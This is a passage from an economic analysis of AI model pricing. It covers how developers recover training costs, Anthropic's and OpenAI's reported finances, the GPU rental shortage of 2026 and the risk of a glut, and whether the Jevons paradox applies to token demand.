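If training costs $50, the model isn't worth building. But a government that paid for the training and sold tasks at $1 would still have ten satisfied customers, so it couldn't detect the mistake from its sales figures. Coase's main objection was that when customers don't have to cover the full cost, nobody finds out whether they value the product enough to justify it. He added that the taxes would distort other decisions, and that people who never use the product would pay for those who do.

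Coase preferred a price in two parts, a fixed fee plus the marginal cost of each unit. If the ten tasks belong to one company, the seller can charge it $35 for access and $1 per task. The company buys all ten and is still $10 better off. This works less well for ten separate customers who each want one task, since the fee is then just a higher price. In Coase's example, each customer also had a separate fixed cost, whereas all users of a model share the cost of training it.

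Some AI pricing has this two-part form. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan costs $20 per person per month, plus usage at API rates. But those rates are well above the likely marginal cost, so the company still recovers much of its fixed cost through token prices. Usage charges brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest.

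### Where the money can come from

A temporary lead is the most direct way to pay for a model. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, reports that models released in the six months before September accounted for more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That makes the six-month case in the example realistic, although many of the older models' customers probably moved to Anthropic's newer models rather than to rivals. Anthropic kept their business, but it had to develop another model to do so.

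Lasting market power would give a developer longer to recover its costs. It could come from products that are hard to switch away from, or from the high cost of training, which keeps most newcomers out. So far, customers seem to switch fairly easily. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them after each new release. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

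A seller can also pay for research and training with income from its other businesses. Google can fund Gemini from advertising and cloud computing, and it may accept a loss on the model if the model makes those businesses more valuable. Such funding also affects companies without other income to draw on, because they have to compete with Google's prices.

Investors have provided large sums. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by mid-2026, including $110.8 billion in the first half of that year. It still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so on balance it had used less than $10 billion of investors' money. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. But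 investors expect a return, so their money mostly delays the point at which prices have to cover costs.

Hotelling's solution is public funding. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model that they had trained on a public supercomputer. Any host can charge for its use without having to recover training costs. Governments have spent far less on models of this kind than private developers spend on theirs.

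### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its filing for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that auditors had checked the annual accounts but not the figures for the first nine months of 2026. The table, in billions of dollars, uses figures from the filing as quoted by Sacra, Strauss and O'Reilly, and others. Some lines are calculated by subtraction.

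| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating expenses | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Revenue therefore covered about 97% of these expenses, including the training of its next models. In early 2025, the company spent $2.51 on computing alone for every dollar of revenue. That fell to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third, when the company bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

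The adjusted margin excludes staff pay in shares and donations of shares to charity. These account for the difference of about $3.1 billion between the third quarter's loss and its adjusted profit. About $2 billion of that was for matching employees' donations, an expense that may not recur on that scale. Paying staff in shares is a regular cost of research, even though no cash leaves the company. Excluding only the $2 billion gives a margin of about 8%, which is probably a better guide to whether prices cover costs than either published figure.

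Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is almost no help in understanding inference, because it includes a $94.3 billion accounting loss for which the company paid out no cash. Some investors had lent Anthropic money that would convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required the company to record a loss on these and similar arrangements.

Lower prices, including cheaper new models and contract discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without these reductions, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so they lowered it by only 3.4%. Ramp's average price for Anthropic fell much faster in August, partly because customers were changing what they bought. The third-quarter results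 also include only about a week of the lower price for Opus 5.5 and none of the price cut on Fable 5.2.

Computing capacity is becoming another large fixed cost. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases planes and must pay for them even when seats are empty. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Sacra reports that at the end of September the company had commitments of $69.8 billion for the following 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If demand fell short, Anthropic would have the same reason to sell cheaply as a host with idle machines.

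### Why estimates of Anthropic's gross margin differed

Before the filing, outside estimates of Anthropic's gross margin varied widely. Rolfes (2026) estimated 29% for the first quarter and projected 44% for the second in *Anthropic*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 65% overall and more than 80% on API sales, according to 虎嗅网's *我每月花5000元养AI，Anthropic拿走了80%毛利* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site.

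Most of the gap comes from training. Rolfes subtracted all of Anthropic's computing costs, or 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter. That figure matches the computing line in the filing, which includes training. SemiAnalysis subtracted only the costs of serving customers. SemiAnalysis builds its estimates up from individual products, price tiers and types of customer (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*).

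With the second quarter's actual costs, Rolfes's method gives a gross margin of 52% instead of the projected 44%. If the true gross margin that quarter was 65%, serving customers cost about $4 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion, and at least $1.5 billion of the $5.6 billion computing bill went to training and other research. Both estimates could be consistent with the filing, since Rolfes's is in effect a margin after the cost of training computation.

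They disagree more seriously about which customers are profitable. Rolfes suggested that margins might be only 15% to 25% on large API customers and more than 60% on light subscribers. SemiAnalysis's figures imply the opposite. If the overall margin is 65%, and usage-based sales make up 79% of revenue at an 80% margin, the margin on subscriptions can be no more than about 9%. The steep discount on Willison's subscription tokens makes the second view more plausible, although he uses far more than a typical subscriber.

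Sacra points out that the computing line includes more than the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't settle the matter. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require AI developers to report token volumes and costs per token, much as oil companies report barrels and the cost of producing them.

### Revenue and losses at other developers

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but the *Financial Times* obtained its audited accounts for 2025. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵) lists a direct cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, research and development costs of $19.2 billion, and an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

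That leaves a gross profit of about $5.6 billion, enough to pay for 29% of the research, up from about 13% in 2024. Revenue grew 3.5-fold between the two years while research spending grew 2.5-fold, so the company was moving towards covering its costs. With the same sales volume and costs in 2025, it would still have needed prices 2.6 times as high to break even.

OpenAI also has to pay for the computing used by its free users. According to figures in 虎嗅网's article, there are nearly a billion of them, and each costs about 70 cents per month, or $7.5 billion a year in total. That reduces OpenAI's gross margin by an estimated 20 to 30 percentage points. Paying customers and investors cover this cost, which OpenAI accepts in the hope that some free users will later subscribe or see advertisements.

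| Developer | Period | Gross margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 27% | calculated from the accounts 赵 quotes |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 43% | calculated from the same accounts |
| Zhipu | 2025 | 41%; API sales 18.9% | annual report, quoted by 虎嗅网 |
| MiniMax | 2025 | 25.4% | company figure, quoted by 虎嗅网 |
| DeepSeek V4 API | 2026 | 70–80% | press report, quoted by 虎嗅网 |
| Anthropic | mid-2026 | about 65%; API sales over 80% | SemiAnalysis estimate, quoted by 虎嗅网 |

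Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that publish many of their models, have low but rising margins. Zhipu's API margin was below 4% a year earlier, and MiniMax's overall margin was 12.2%.

According to 虎嗅网's article, inference costs fall about 50-fold a year and developers keep the savings. But the 50-fold figure comes from Epoch AI's study of prices for a fixed level of performance, so it can't show that costs fell while prices didn't. The rise in margins is better evidence that developers kept some of the savings, although Anthropic's margins could also have risen because it used more of its machines' capacity and because customers changed what they bought.

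DeepSeek's 75% margin helps show whether its low prices covered its costs, but the answer depends on when it earned that margin. If it did so before it cut the price of V4 Pro by three-quarters in June, the new price only just covered the cost of serving. If it did so afterwards, the new price was still four times that cost.

A developer that loses money may still have profitable models. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a model that earns $4 billion above its running costs the next year, when the company also spends $8 billion on a successor. The company reports a loss of $4 billion that year, although the first model has returned twice what it cost. The loss is worrying only if the successor fails to do the same. If the accounts combine all research in one line, a reader can't tell this company from one whose models never pay for themselves.

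### How open-weight developers pay for their models

An open-weight developer pays for training and then lets competitors sell the model. It can still earn money from its own API, and Zhang and colleagues found that most developers charge well above the cheapest outside host. Several Chinese developers raised prices in 2026. Zhipu increased the monthly price of its most popular coding plan from 149 yuan to 538, its third increase in a year. Moonshot launched its open-weight Kimi K3 at five or six times its previous prices, though the new model is much larger and costs more to run.

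DeepSeek's and Zhipu's revenues are still small compared with Anthropic's. 虎嗅网 quotes annualised revenue of nearly $500 million for DeepSeek and 1.7 billion yuan (about $240 million) for Zhipu's API. Together, these are about 1% of the $80 billion that Sacra estimates for Anthropic at the end of October.

Open-weight developers can manage on less income partly because they spend less on research and training. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Outside companies that host V3 paid none of these development costs. If DeepSeek had sold as many tokens every day for a year as it served on the day in February 2025 for which it published figures, the final run would have added 2 cents per million tokens to a serving cost of about 11 cents. If total development cost twenty times as much as the final run, it would have added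 about 40 cents.

The rest of the money comes from the same sources as for closed models. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares to the public in 2026. Meta paid for its Llama models with advertising revenue, and Alibaba's Qwen models bring customers to its cloud service. Lower model prices can even help a company like Alibaba if they increase demand for the computing it sells. Chinese developers can also draw on state support.

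### If model development slows

Lorica argues that Anthropic could raise its margin for a time by cutting research but would give competitors an opening. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading developer would lose 87% of its market share within a year, which suggests that the higher margin wouldn't last long. Anthropic seems to agree, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company as planning to have its models automate AI research and expecting to lose to rivals if that fails.

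A slowdown across the whole industry, by contrast, would lower the break-even price by keeping models in use longer. In the earlier example, if a model sold 5 quadrillion tokens a year for four years, development would add only 10 cents per million tokens to its break-even price, which would fall from $0.90 to $0.60.

Competition might push the price down further, to the running cost of $0.50, as other developers offered equally good models. The money already spent on training wouldn't prevent this, just as the typists' wages didn't keep the price of phone directories high. At Anthropic's estimated gross margin of 65%, prices could fall by almost two-thirds before they reached the direct cost of serving customers. Prices couldn't stay quite that low, because the company would still have to pay for sales, administration and support.

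If prices fell that far, some developers would probably leave the market or merge, and the remaining companies might then be able to raise prices. A slowdown caused by a lack of money could have this effect quickly, because the companies that depend most on investors would be the first to leave or merge. Customers would get today's capabilities more cheaply at first but wait longer for better ones.

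### If open-weight developers stop publishing

Developers can't take back the weights they have released. Hosts could keep selling those models at close to the cost of running them, so work that existing open-weight models do well would stay cheap. Better chips and software would continue to make it cheaper.

Open-weight models would no longer match new capabilities of closed models within months, so buyers who wanted the latest capabilities would eventually have to choose among closed models. The price would then depend on how hard OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other closed developers competed with each other, and each could keep its premium for longer.

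Developers may also withhold some models and publish others. In 2025 Alibaba sold its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only through its own service while it continued to publish smaller ones. Another option is a licence that charges commercial hosts a fee for each token they sell. The fee would help pay for training, but it would also add to every host's marginal cost, so even perfect competition between hosts would no longer bring the price down to the cost of the machines.

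## Shortages of computing capacity

Competition between hosts brings the price of a token down to the cost of the machines only if there are enough machines, and for much of 2026 there were too few. In March, buyers often found no Nvidia chips to rent on any terms. In November, SpaceX was asking small customers for about $15 an hour for chips that cost a large cloud company less than $2 an hour to own.

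### How a shortage raises the price

When every machine is busy, the price rises until enough buyers drop out for the rest to fit. Suppose sellers have capacity for 100 units of inference, and each unit costs $1 to supply, including the cost of the machines. At a price of $1, customers want 150 units. How far the price has to rise depends on the elasticity of demand. If elasticity is the same at every price, the formula is:

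price = $1 × (units wanted at $1 ÷ capacity)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

With an elasticity of 1, the price rises to $1.50. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers cut back less in response to higher prices, so the price rises to $2.25. With an elasticity of 2, it rises only to $1.22. The excess over the $1 cost is scarcity rent, which totals $50, $125 and $22 respectively on the 100 units. The table shows how the price changes if sellers then add machines.

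| Capacity | Price if elasticity is 0.5 | Price if elasticity is 1 | Price if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.25 | $1.50 | $1.22 |
| 125 | $1.44 | $1.20 | $1.10 |
| 150 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 200 | $0.56 | $0.75 | $0.87 |

Increasing capacity by a quarter removes about half of the rent in all three cases. At 200 units, the price is below full cost, so sellers lose part of what they spent on machines.

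SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in spring 2026, places the market near the left-hand column. It argues that demand was fairly inelastic for the time being because AI tools were returning five to ten times what they cost. Rents could therefore rise a lot before customers stopped renting. SemiAnalysis uses these tools heavily and helps to arrange GPU rentals, so its view of their value may not be typical.

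Sellers at full capacity don't always raise prices enough to bring demand down to what they can serve. Companies that rent out GPUs on demand usually post a price and change it only occasionally, so a shortage first appears as a "sold out" notice. AI developers also ration access. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited its coding tool to subscribers paying at least $100 a month and blocked some outside software from using its models. When sellers ration, the posted price understates the shortage, and the customers who get served keep some of the scarcity rent.

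### GPU rents in 2025 and 2026

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected rents for Nvidia's H100 to keep falling as its newer Blackwell chips arrived. Cloud companies had spare machines and competed to rent them out. The rent on a one-year H100 contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis's survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, but rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Coding agents were using far more computing than chatbots had, and image and video generation added to demand.

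Supply also grew more slowly than planned. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped projects that they no longer expected to earn a good return. By then, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

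Rents for newer chips rose faster. On an index from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, the hourly rent for a Blackwell B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. It had reached $6.75 by early September, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The rent for an H100, by then a four-year-old chip, rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour, because companies that couldn't get newer chips rented old ones. The investor Michael Burry had argued a year earlier that technology companies were overstating their profits by writing off AI chips too slowly. Rising rents for old chips are evidence against that, at least while the shortage lasts.

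These figures are less precise than they look. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed H100 deals with advertised prices. The median advertised price was $3.53, 29% more than the $2.74 customers were paying. The shortage was mainly of recent chips. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks advertised prices over a longer period, the median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though partly because more expensive models joined the group. For chips released from 2020 to 2023 it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older ones it fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

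Rents began to fall in the autumn. Parekh reports that by late November, Ornn's index for the B300, an improved B200, was down 24% from mid-October. The H200 was down 16% and the B200 about 9% from early November. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and rents out chips, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Even the lower price was about six times what it costs a large cloud company to own a B200, so the scarcity rent had shrunk but there was not yet a glut.

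### Why short-term computing cost more

Most large customers don't pay these rents. AI developers usually sign four- or five-year contracts, often for 24,000 chips or more. Cloud companies like such contracts because they can borrow against them on good terms. Mid-sized customers tend to sign for one to three years, and on-demand customers largely rent the capacity that is left.

When people expect a shortage to ease, a long contract has a lower hourly rate than a short one because it also covers the years after the shortage. Suppose everyone expects the rent on a chip to be $8 an hour next year and then $5, $4, $3 and $2 in the following years as more machines arrive. Ignoring interest, a five-year contract at the average of $4.40 costs the customer the same as five one-year contracts. A customer who needs the chip only for next year pays $8. If people expect rents to rise, the long contract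 has the higher rate. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later.

By autumn, computing capacity cost more under short contracts than under long ones. Nolan reports that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to computing bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. SpaceX's prices suggest how large the gap could be. Its reduced rate for Blackwell chips was at least twice the $4.90 an hour that Nishball and colleagues calculated in May for a five-year contract on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's more powerful next system.

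Anthropic responded to the shortage by signing more long-term contracts. Its filing lists about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, and Mowshowitz estimates that roughly $800 billion of this is for computing. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although the payments are spread over many years and revenue has been growing quickly. Some of the money is for data centres dedicated to Anthropic, which the company expects will replace short-term capacity at a lower cost.

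In the meantime, Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026), the bill rises to $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the machines. At $9.3 billion a quarter, that is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. The contract allows cancellation at 90 days' notice after early 2027. Anthropic executives told analysts that the rental would not continue past the middle of that year, but Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said Anthropic had told him it would very probably rent more.

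A long contract also exposes a developer to changes in the market price. A developer that has locked in chips at $4.40 an hour and could sublet them for $8 earns $3.60 an hour in scarcity rent. If the market price drops to $2, it loses $2.40 an hour for the rest of the contract.

### Choosing between inference and training

A developer can use many of its chips either to serve customers or for research and training. DeepSeek, for example, uses chips that serve customers during the day for research and training at night. In a shortage, a developer has to choose between these uses, and it gains by moving chips from one to the other until an additional chip would be worth the same in either.

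The chip that produces 2,000 tokens a second makes 7.2 million an hour. At an ownership cost of $1.86 an hour, a million tokens cost 26 cents. If the owner could rent out the chip for $10 an hour, it gives up $1.39 for every million tokens it produces. Training may be worth even more. Suppose 40,000 extra chips would finish a new model a month sooner, and the early release would bring in $500 million. That month takes about 29 million chip-hours, so training earns about $17 an hour from each chip. The developer should then sell tokens from these chips only if they bring in more than $2.38 per million. It would do better to rent outside chips for inference at $10 an hour and keep its own for training.

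凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that Musk was looking for outside chips to run Grok, so that SpaceX could use all its unrented capacity at Colossus 2, its newer data centre, for training. He wanted only Nvidia GB300s that already had power. Six months earlier, SpaceX had rented an older site, Colossus 1, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, describes how delays in the links to other data centres and a mismatch of chips had made the site hard to use for Grok.

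The alternative use depends on how the chips are connected. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, while a small group can serve customers by itself. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk said in late November that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper and that some tightly connected ones were getting more expensive. He benefits if people believe this, because he has large clusters to rent out. But the claim makes economic sense, because developers can base their bids for large clusters on the expected value of their next model, while a small cluster can earn little more than what its tokens sell for. If that gap persists, inference will become cheap on small clusters well before the shortage of training capacity ends.

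### Who receives the scarcity rent

Part of what a customer pays for tokens passes from the model developer to a cloud company, then to Nvidia or another chip designer, and then to the firms that manufacture the chips and memory. Another part goes to power suppliers. Any of these companies can collect scarcity rent if it controls something in short supply and is willing to charge for it.

In early 2026, model developers collected much of the profit from the shortage. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in a few months. The cost of producing tokens fell, and customers moved to its more expensive models. The shortage also weakened price competition, since no developer had enough machines to serve its rivals' customers as well.

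Cloud companies' gains depended on when they had signed their contracts. A typical five-year project with GB300 chips earned a return of about 15.6% a year, close to the minimum these companies require to build. They had already promised the chips at a fixed rent, so their customers benefited when rents later rose. Companies with short contracts could charge the new rate as each contract ended.

Nvidia planned to charge only about 2% more per watt for Vera Rubin than for the GB300, although performance per watt more than doubled. Its gross margin on a whole system was already around 75%. Nishball and colleagues compared the lowest and highest rents that a Rubin chip could command. A cloud company needs about $4.92 an hour to earn its usual return. A customer renting for training could pay up to $12.25 an hour before the GB300 became the better deal, judged by advertised arithmetic speed.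 Nvidia, the cloud company and the customer can divide the $7.33 difference among them. At a rent of $8, the cloud company would earn 38% a year and the customer would still pay a third less than on a GB300 for the same arithmetic.

They suggest that Nvidia gave up this money to avoid the attention of competition regulators and to discourage customers from moving to other chips. It did charge smaller cloud companies more for networking equipment, up to twice as much for one switch. But because networking is a small part of the bill, paying nearly double for it raises the cost of a full system by only about 10%.

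TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, also kept its prices fairly stable, even though orders for its most sought-after process were set to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026. Its prices were still well above cost, with a gross margin of about 60% in 2025. Memory makers, by contrast, let prices rise about sixfold in a year. SK Hynix, one of the largest, had already reported an operating profit of 49% of revenue for 2025. Doubling the price of electricity would add only about 20 cents to the hourly cost of a GB200, so power matters more as a limit on how many chips can run.

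In May, Nishball and colleagues expected developers to keep their high margins, because demand would exceed supply for the foreseeable future and the best models had no close substitutes. Since then, token prices have fallen, and expensive short-term computing capacity has cut into Anthropic's margin. Some of the extra profit created by the shortage has moved from developers to chip owners.

### Why token prices fell while chips were scarce

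According to Parekh, B200 rents rose 48% from late August to late November 2026, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. That is possible if each chip produces more tokens. If rent were the seller's only cost and its margin stayed the same, each chip would have had to produce 2.9 times as many tokens an hour.

Newer chips and better software have raised output. In tests that Nishball and colleagues cite, the best GB300 setup produced 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 setup, although the GB300 cost only about 70% more to own. Even if a shortage tripled the GB300's ownership cost, a token would cost less than a third of what it did on the H100.

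But a threefold gain in three months is a lot for a company that already runs its models well, so other changes must explain part of the gap. Anthropic's customers were using more cheap cached input. Anthropic also had long contracts at older, lower rents, so its average cost rose by less than the market rate. It could have charged as if every chip cost the market rate, but OpenAI was cutting prices, and Anthropic would have risked losing customers who would be hard to win back.

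A fall in token prices is therefore weak evidence that computing has become plentiful. A contributor to a CFA UK forum for investment professionals makes the same point, adding that money alone can't quickly remove some limits on supply, because grid connections, permits and construction can take years. The rent for a given chip is a better sign of scarcity, since better software doesn't directly lower it. Rents can still mislead when a newer chip makes the old one less attractive.

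### From shortage to glut

High rents encourage companies to order more machines, but the machines arrive a year or more later. During the wait, rents stay high and more companies place orders. Cloud companies also buy early to avoid the next price rise, which makes the shortage worse. When the machines arrive together, capacity can overshoot demand.

Goldman Sachs expects the largest American cloud companies to make $800 billion of capital investments in 2026 and another $1.1 trillion in 2027, Phillips reports. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. Newer chips are also more powerful, so computing capacity should grow faster than chip shipments.

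Some of this supply was already affecting rents in November. 凤凰网 reports that, in SemiAnalysis's data, contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% that month, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. It lists three sources of new capacity: Nvidia and several partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years; SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts; and about 300 megawatts had lost their overseas customers because of American export rules. Together, that is enough power for nearly two million GB300s. A customer could already book 20,000 of the chips for February 2027, whereas for most of 2026 five-year contracts had taken almost all new machines.

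SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to this extra supply and sees no weakening of demand. Two reports from The Information are less favourable to sellers. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who believe that some start-ups rented too much. Start-ups that sublet their chips add to supply, just as new data centres do. According to Parekh, Anthropic has also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to others at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

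If supply overshoots, the price can fall below full cost. In the earlier example, with capacity of 200 units and an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls to 56 cents. If electricity accounts for 11 cents of the $1 cost, sellers have 45 cents left to cover the other 89 cents, so they recover only about half of what they spent on machines and buildings. They still lose less by selling than by shutting down, so with a large enough surplus, the price could drop close to 11 cents.

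The losses would fall first on companies that borrowed to build without tenants. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of bonds vulnerable if token prices fall. The bonds financed data centres for specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Developers with long contracts would also be exposed, because they would owe the old rent while competitors paid a lower one.

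Optical fibre went through such a cycle around 2000. American telecommunications companies laid tens of millions of miles of it in the late 1990s. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was doubling about once a year. New equipment also let each strand carry far more data, much as better software now gets more tokens from each chip. In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that less than 3% of the installed fibre was in use. Global Crossing, which had built an international network, filed for bankruptcy that January with $12.4 billion of debt and assets that it listed at $22.4 billion. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million, which valued the whole at about $400 million. The new owners could profit at prices that would never have repaid the original investors.

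AI chips differ from that fibre in two ways. Most of the fibre had never carried any traffic, whereas for most of 2026 companies were using almost every recent AI chip they could get. Fibre also lasts for decades, so internet companies were still benefiting from the cheap surplus many years later. AI servers last only a few years, and newer chips can make old ones uneconomic even sooner. A glut of chips would probably end faster, as owners retired old machines and stopped ordering replacements. Prices would then have to rise back towards full cost before anyone had reason to build again.

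## How buyers respond when prices fall

New machines and better software make tokens cheaper. Customers then buy more tokens, but their total spending can rise or fall. That spending has to pay for the machines, the research and the training.

### When a price cut raises spending

A seller that halves its price has to sell twice as many tokens to bring in the same money. If elasticity is the same at every price, the change in spending is:

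spending after ÷ spending before = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

| Elasticity | Tokens sold after the price halves | Spending after the price halves | Spending after a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 0.3 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times | 10 times |

Customers buy more in every row, but they spend more only when elasticity is above one.

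Higher spending doesn't always mean higher profit, because the extra tokens cost money to produce. Suppose a million tokens sell for $1 and cost 20 cents to produce, an 80% margin like the one SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic's API sales. Each million then contributes 80 cents towards research and other fixed costs. If the price drops to 50 cents and the production cost stays the same, each million contributes only 30 cents. The seller must then sell about 2.7 times as many tokens to contribute the same total, which requires an elasticity of about 1.4. If the production cost also halves, selling twice as many tokens is enough, and the required elasticity is back to one.

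### What the Jevons paradox claims

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. An engine that needs half as much coal makes steam power cheaper. If factories respond by using more than twice as much steam power, they burn more coal than before.

The paradox is therefore that people use more of a resource in total because each unit of output needs less of it. For inference, the resource is chip time or electricity, and tokens are the output, as steam power was when the resource was coal. In the competitive market that Demirer and colleagues describe, where price equals marginal cost, spending and resource use rise and fall together, so the paradox occurs when elasticity is above one.

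That shortcut fails when price and cost move separately. In the table, customers start by buying 100 units of tokens for $100, and producing those tokens takes 100 chip-hours.

| Change | Elasticity | Tokens | Spending | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time per token and price both halve | 0.5 | 141 | $71 | 71 |
| Chip time per token and price both halve | 1.5 | 283 | $141 | 141 |
| Price halves, chip time per token stays the same | 0.5 | 141 | $71 | 141 |
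| Chip time per token halves, price stays the same | any | 100 | $100 | 50 |

Only the second row is a Jevons paradox. In the third, the seller has given up some of its margin, so chipmakers gain while the seller loses revenue. Token use rises in three of the four rows, including one in which chip use falls, so growth in token use alone is weak evidence of growth in chip use or revenue. Phillips reports that people in the industry have often cited the paradox to play down falling token prices. That argument may reassure Nvidia's shareholders, but shareholders in OpenAI or Anthropic also need revenue to rise.

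In a shortage, every chip is already busy, so total chip time can't increase. If elasticity is above one, greater efficiency raises chip rents instead, because the extra tokens from each chip more than make up for the lower price per token. Rents for Nvidia's B200 rose between late August and late November 2026 while token prices fell, but demand was also growing for other reasons.

### One host, one model and the whole market

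How buyers respond to a price cut depends on how many sellers cut their prices. Suppose a host sells 100 units a day of an open-weight model, and a 1% price cut brings it five more, an elasticity of 5. Three of those units come from other hosts of the same model, one and a half come from other models, and half a unit is new use.

If every host of that model cuts its price by 1%, none of them takes customers from the others. Each gains only the two units that come from other models and new use, so the elasticity for the model is 2. If the sellers of all models cut their prices by 1%, they gain only the new use, and the elasticity for the whole market is 0.5. A host can therefore expect more revenue if it alone cuts its price, but less if the sellers of all models cut theirs too.

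Whether the Jevons paradox holds depends on the elasticity of demand across the whole market. Most of the available data describe individual hosts or models, because their prices differ on the same day, which allows demand to be compared at different prices. The market as a whole has no such comparison, and its price changes at the same time as other influences on demand, so the effect of price is hard to isolate.

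### What host prices reveal about demand

Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 daily observations of hosts selling open-weight models on OpenRouter. For each host, model and day, they related the number of tokens sold to the price, the speed of the output, the delay before it starts and the longest text the host accepts:

log(tokens) = *a* × log(price) + *b* × log(speed) + *c* × log(delay) + *d* × log(text length) + controls

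The elasticity is *a* with its sign reversed. With controls only for the date, the estimate was 0.55. That is too low, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides part of the response to price. Adding a control for each model raised the estimate to 1.08. The preferred estimate, 1.11, also controls for each host's usual popularity and for daily changes in demand for each model, so it measures how buyers respond when one host's price moves relative to its rivals' prices.

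Demirer and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. If a host that undercuts its rivals gains barely enough customers to keep its revenue steady, a price cut by all hosts should increase demand by less, because no host would be taking customers from another. The market's elasticity would then be below one. They do not rule out a larger response over several years, since companies take time to decide how to use AI.

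The estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter even for hosts, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% range of about 0.7 to 1.5. It also conflicts with what hosts seem to earn. Under the markup rule, an elasticity of 1.11 implies a margin of 90%, or a price ten times marginal cost, but Erdil found leading hosts charging less than twice the rental cost of their chips in 2024. A margin of 50% would imply an elasticity of 2, and a thinner margin a higher one.

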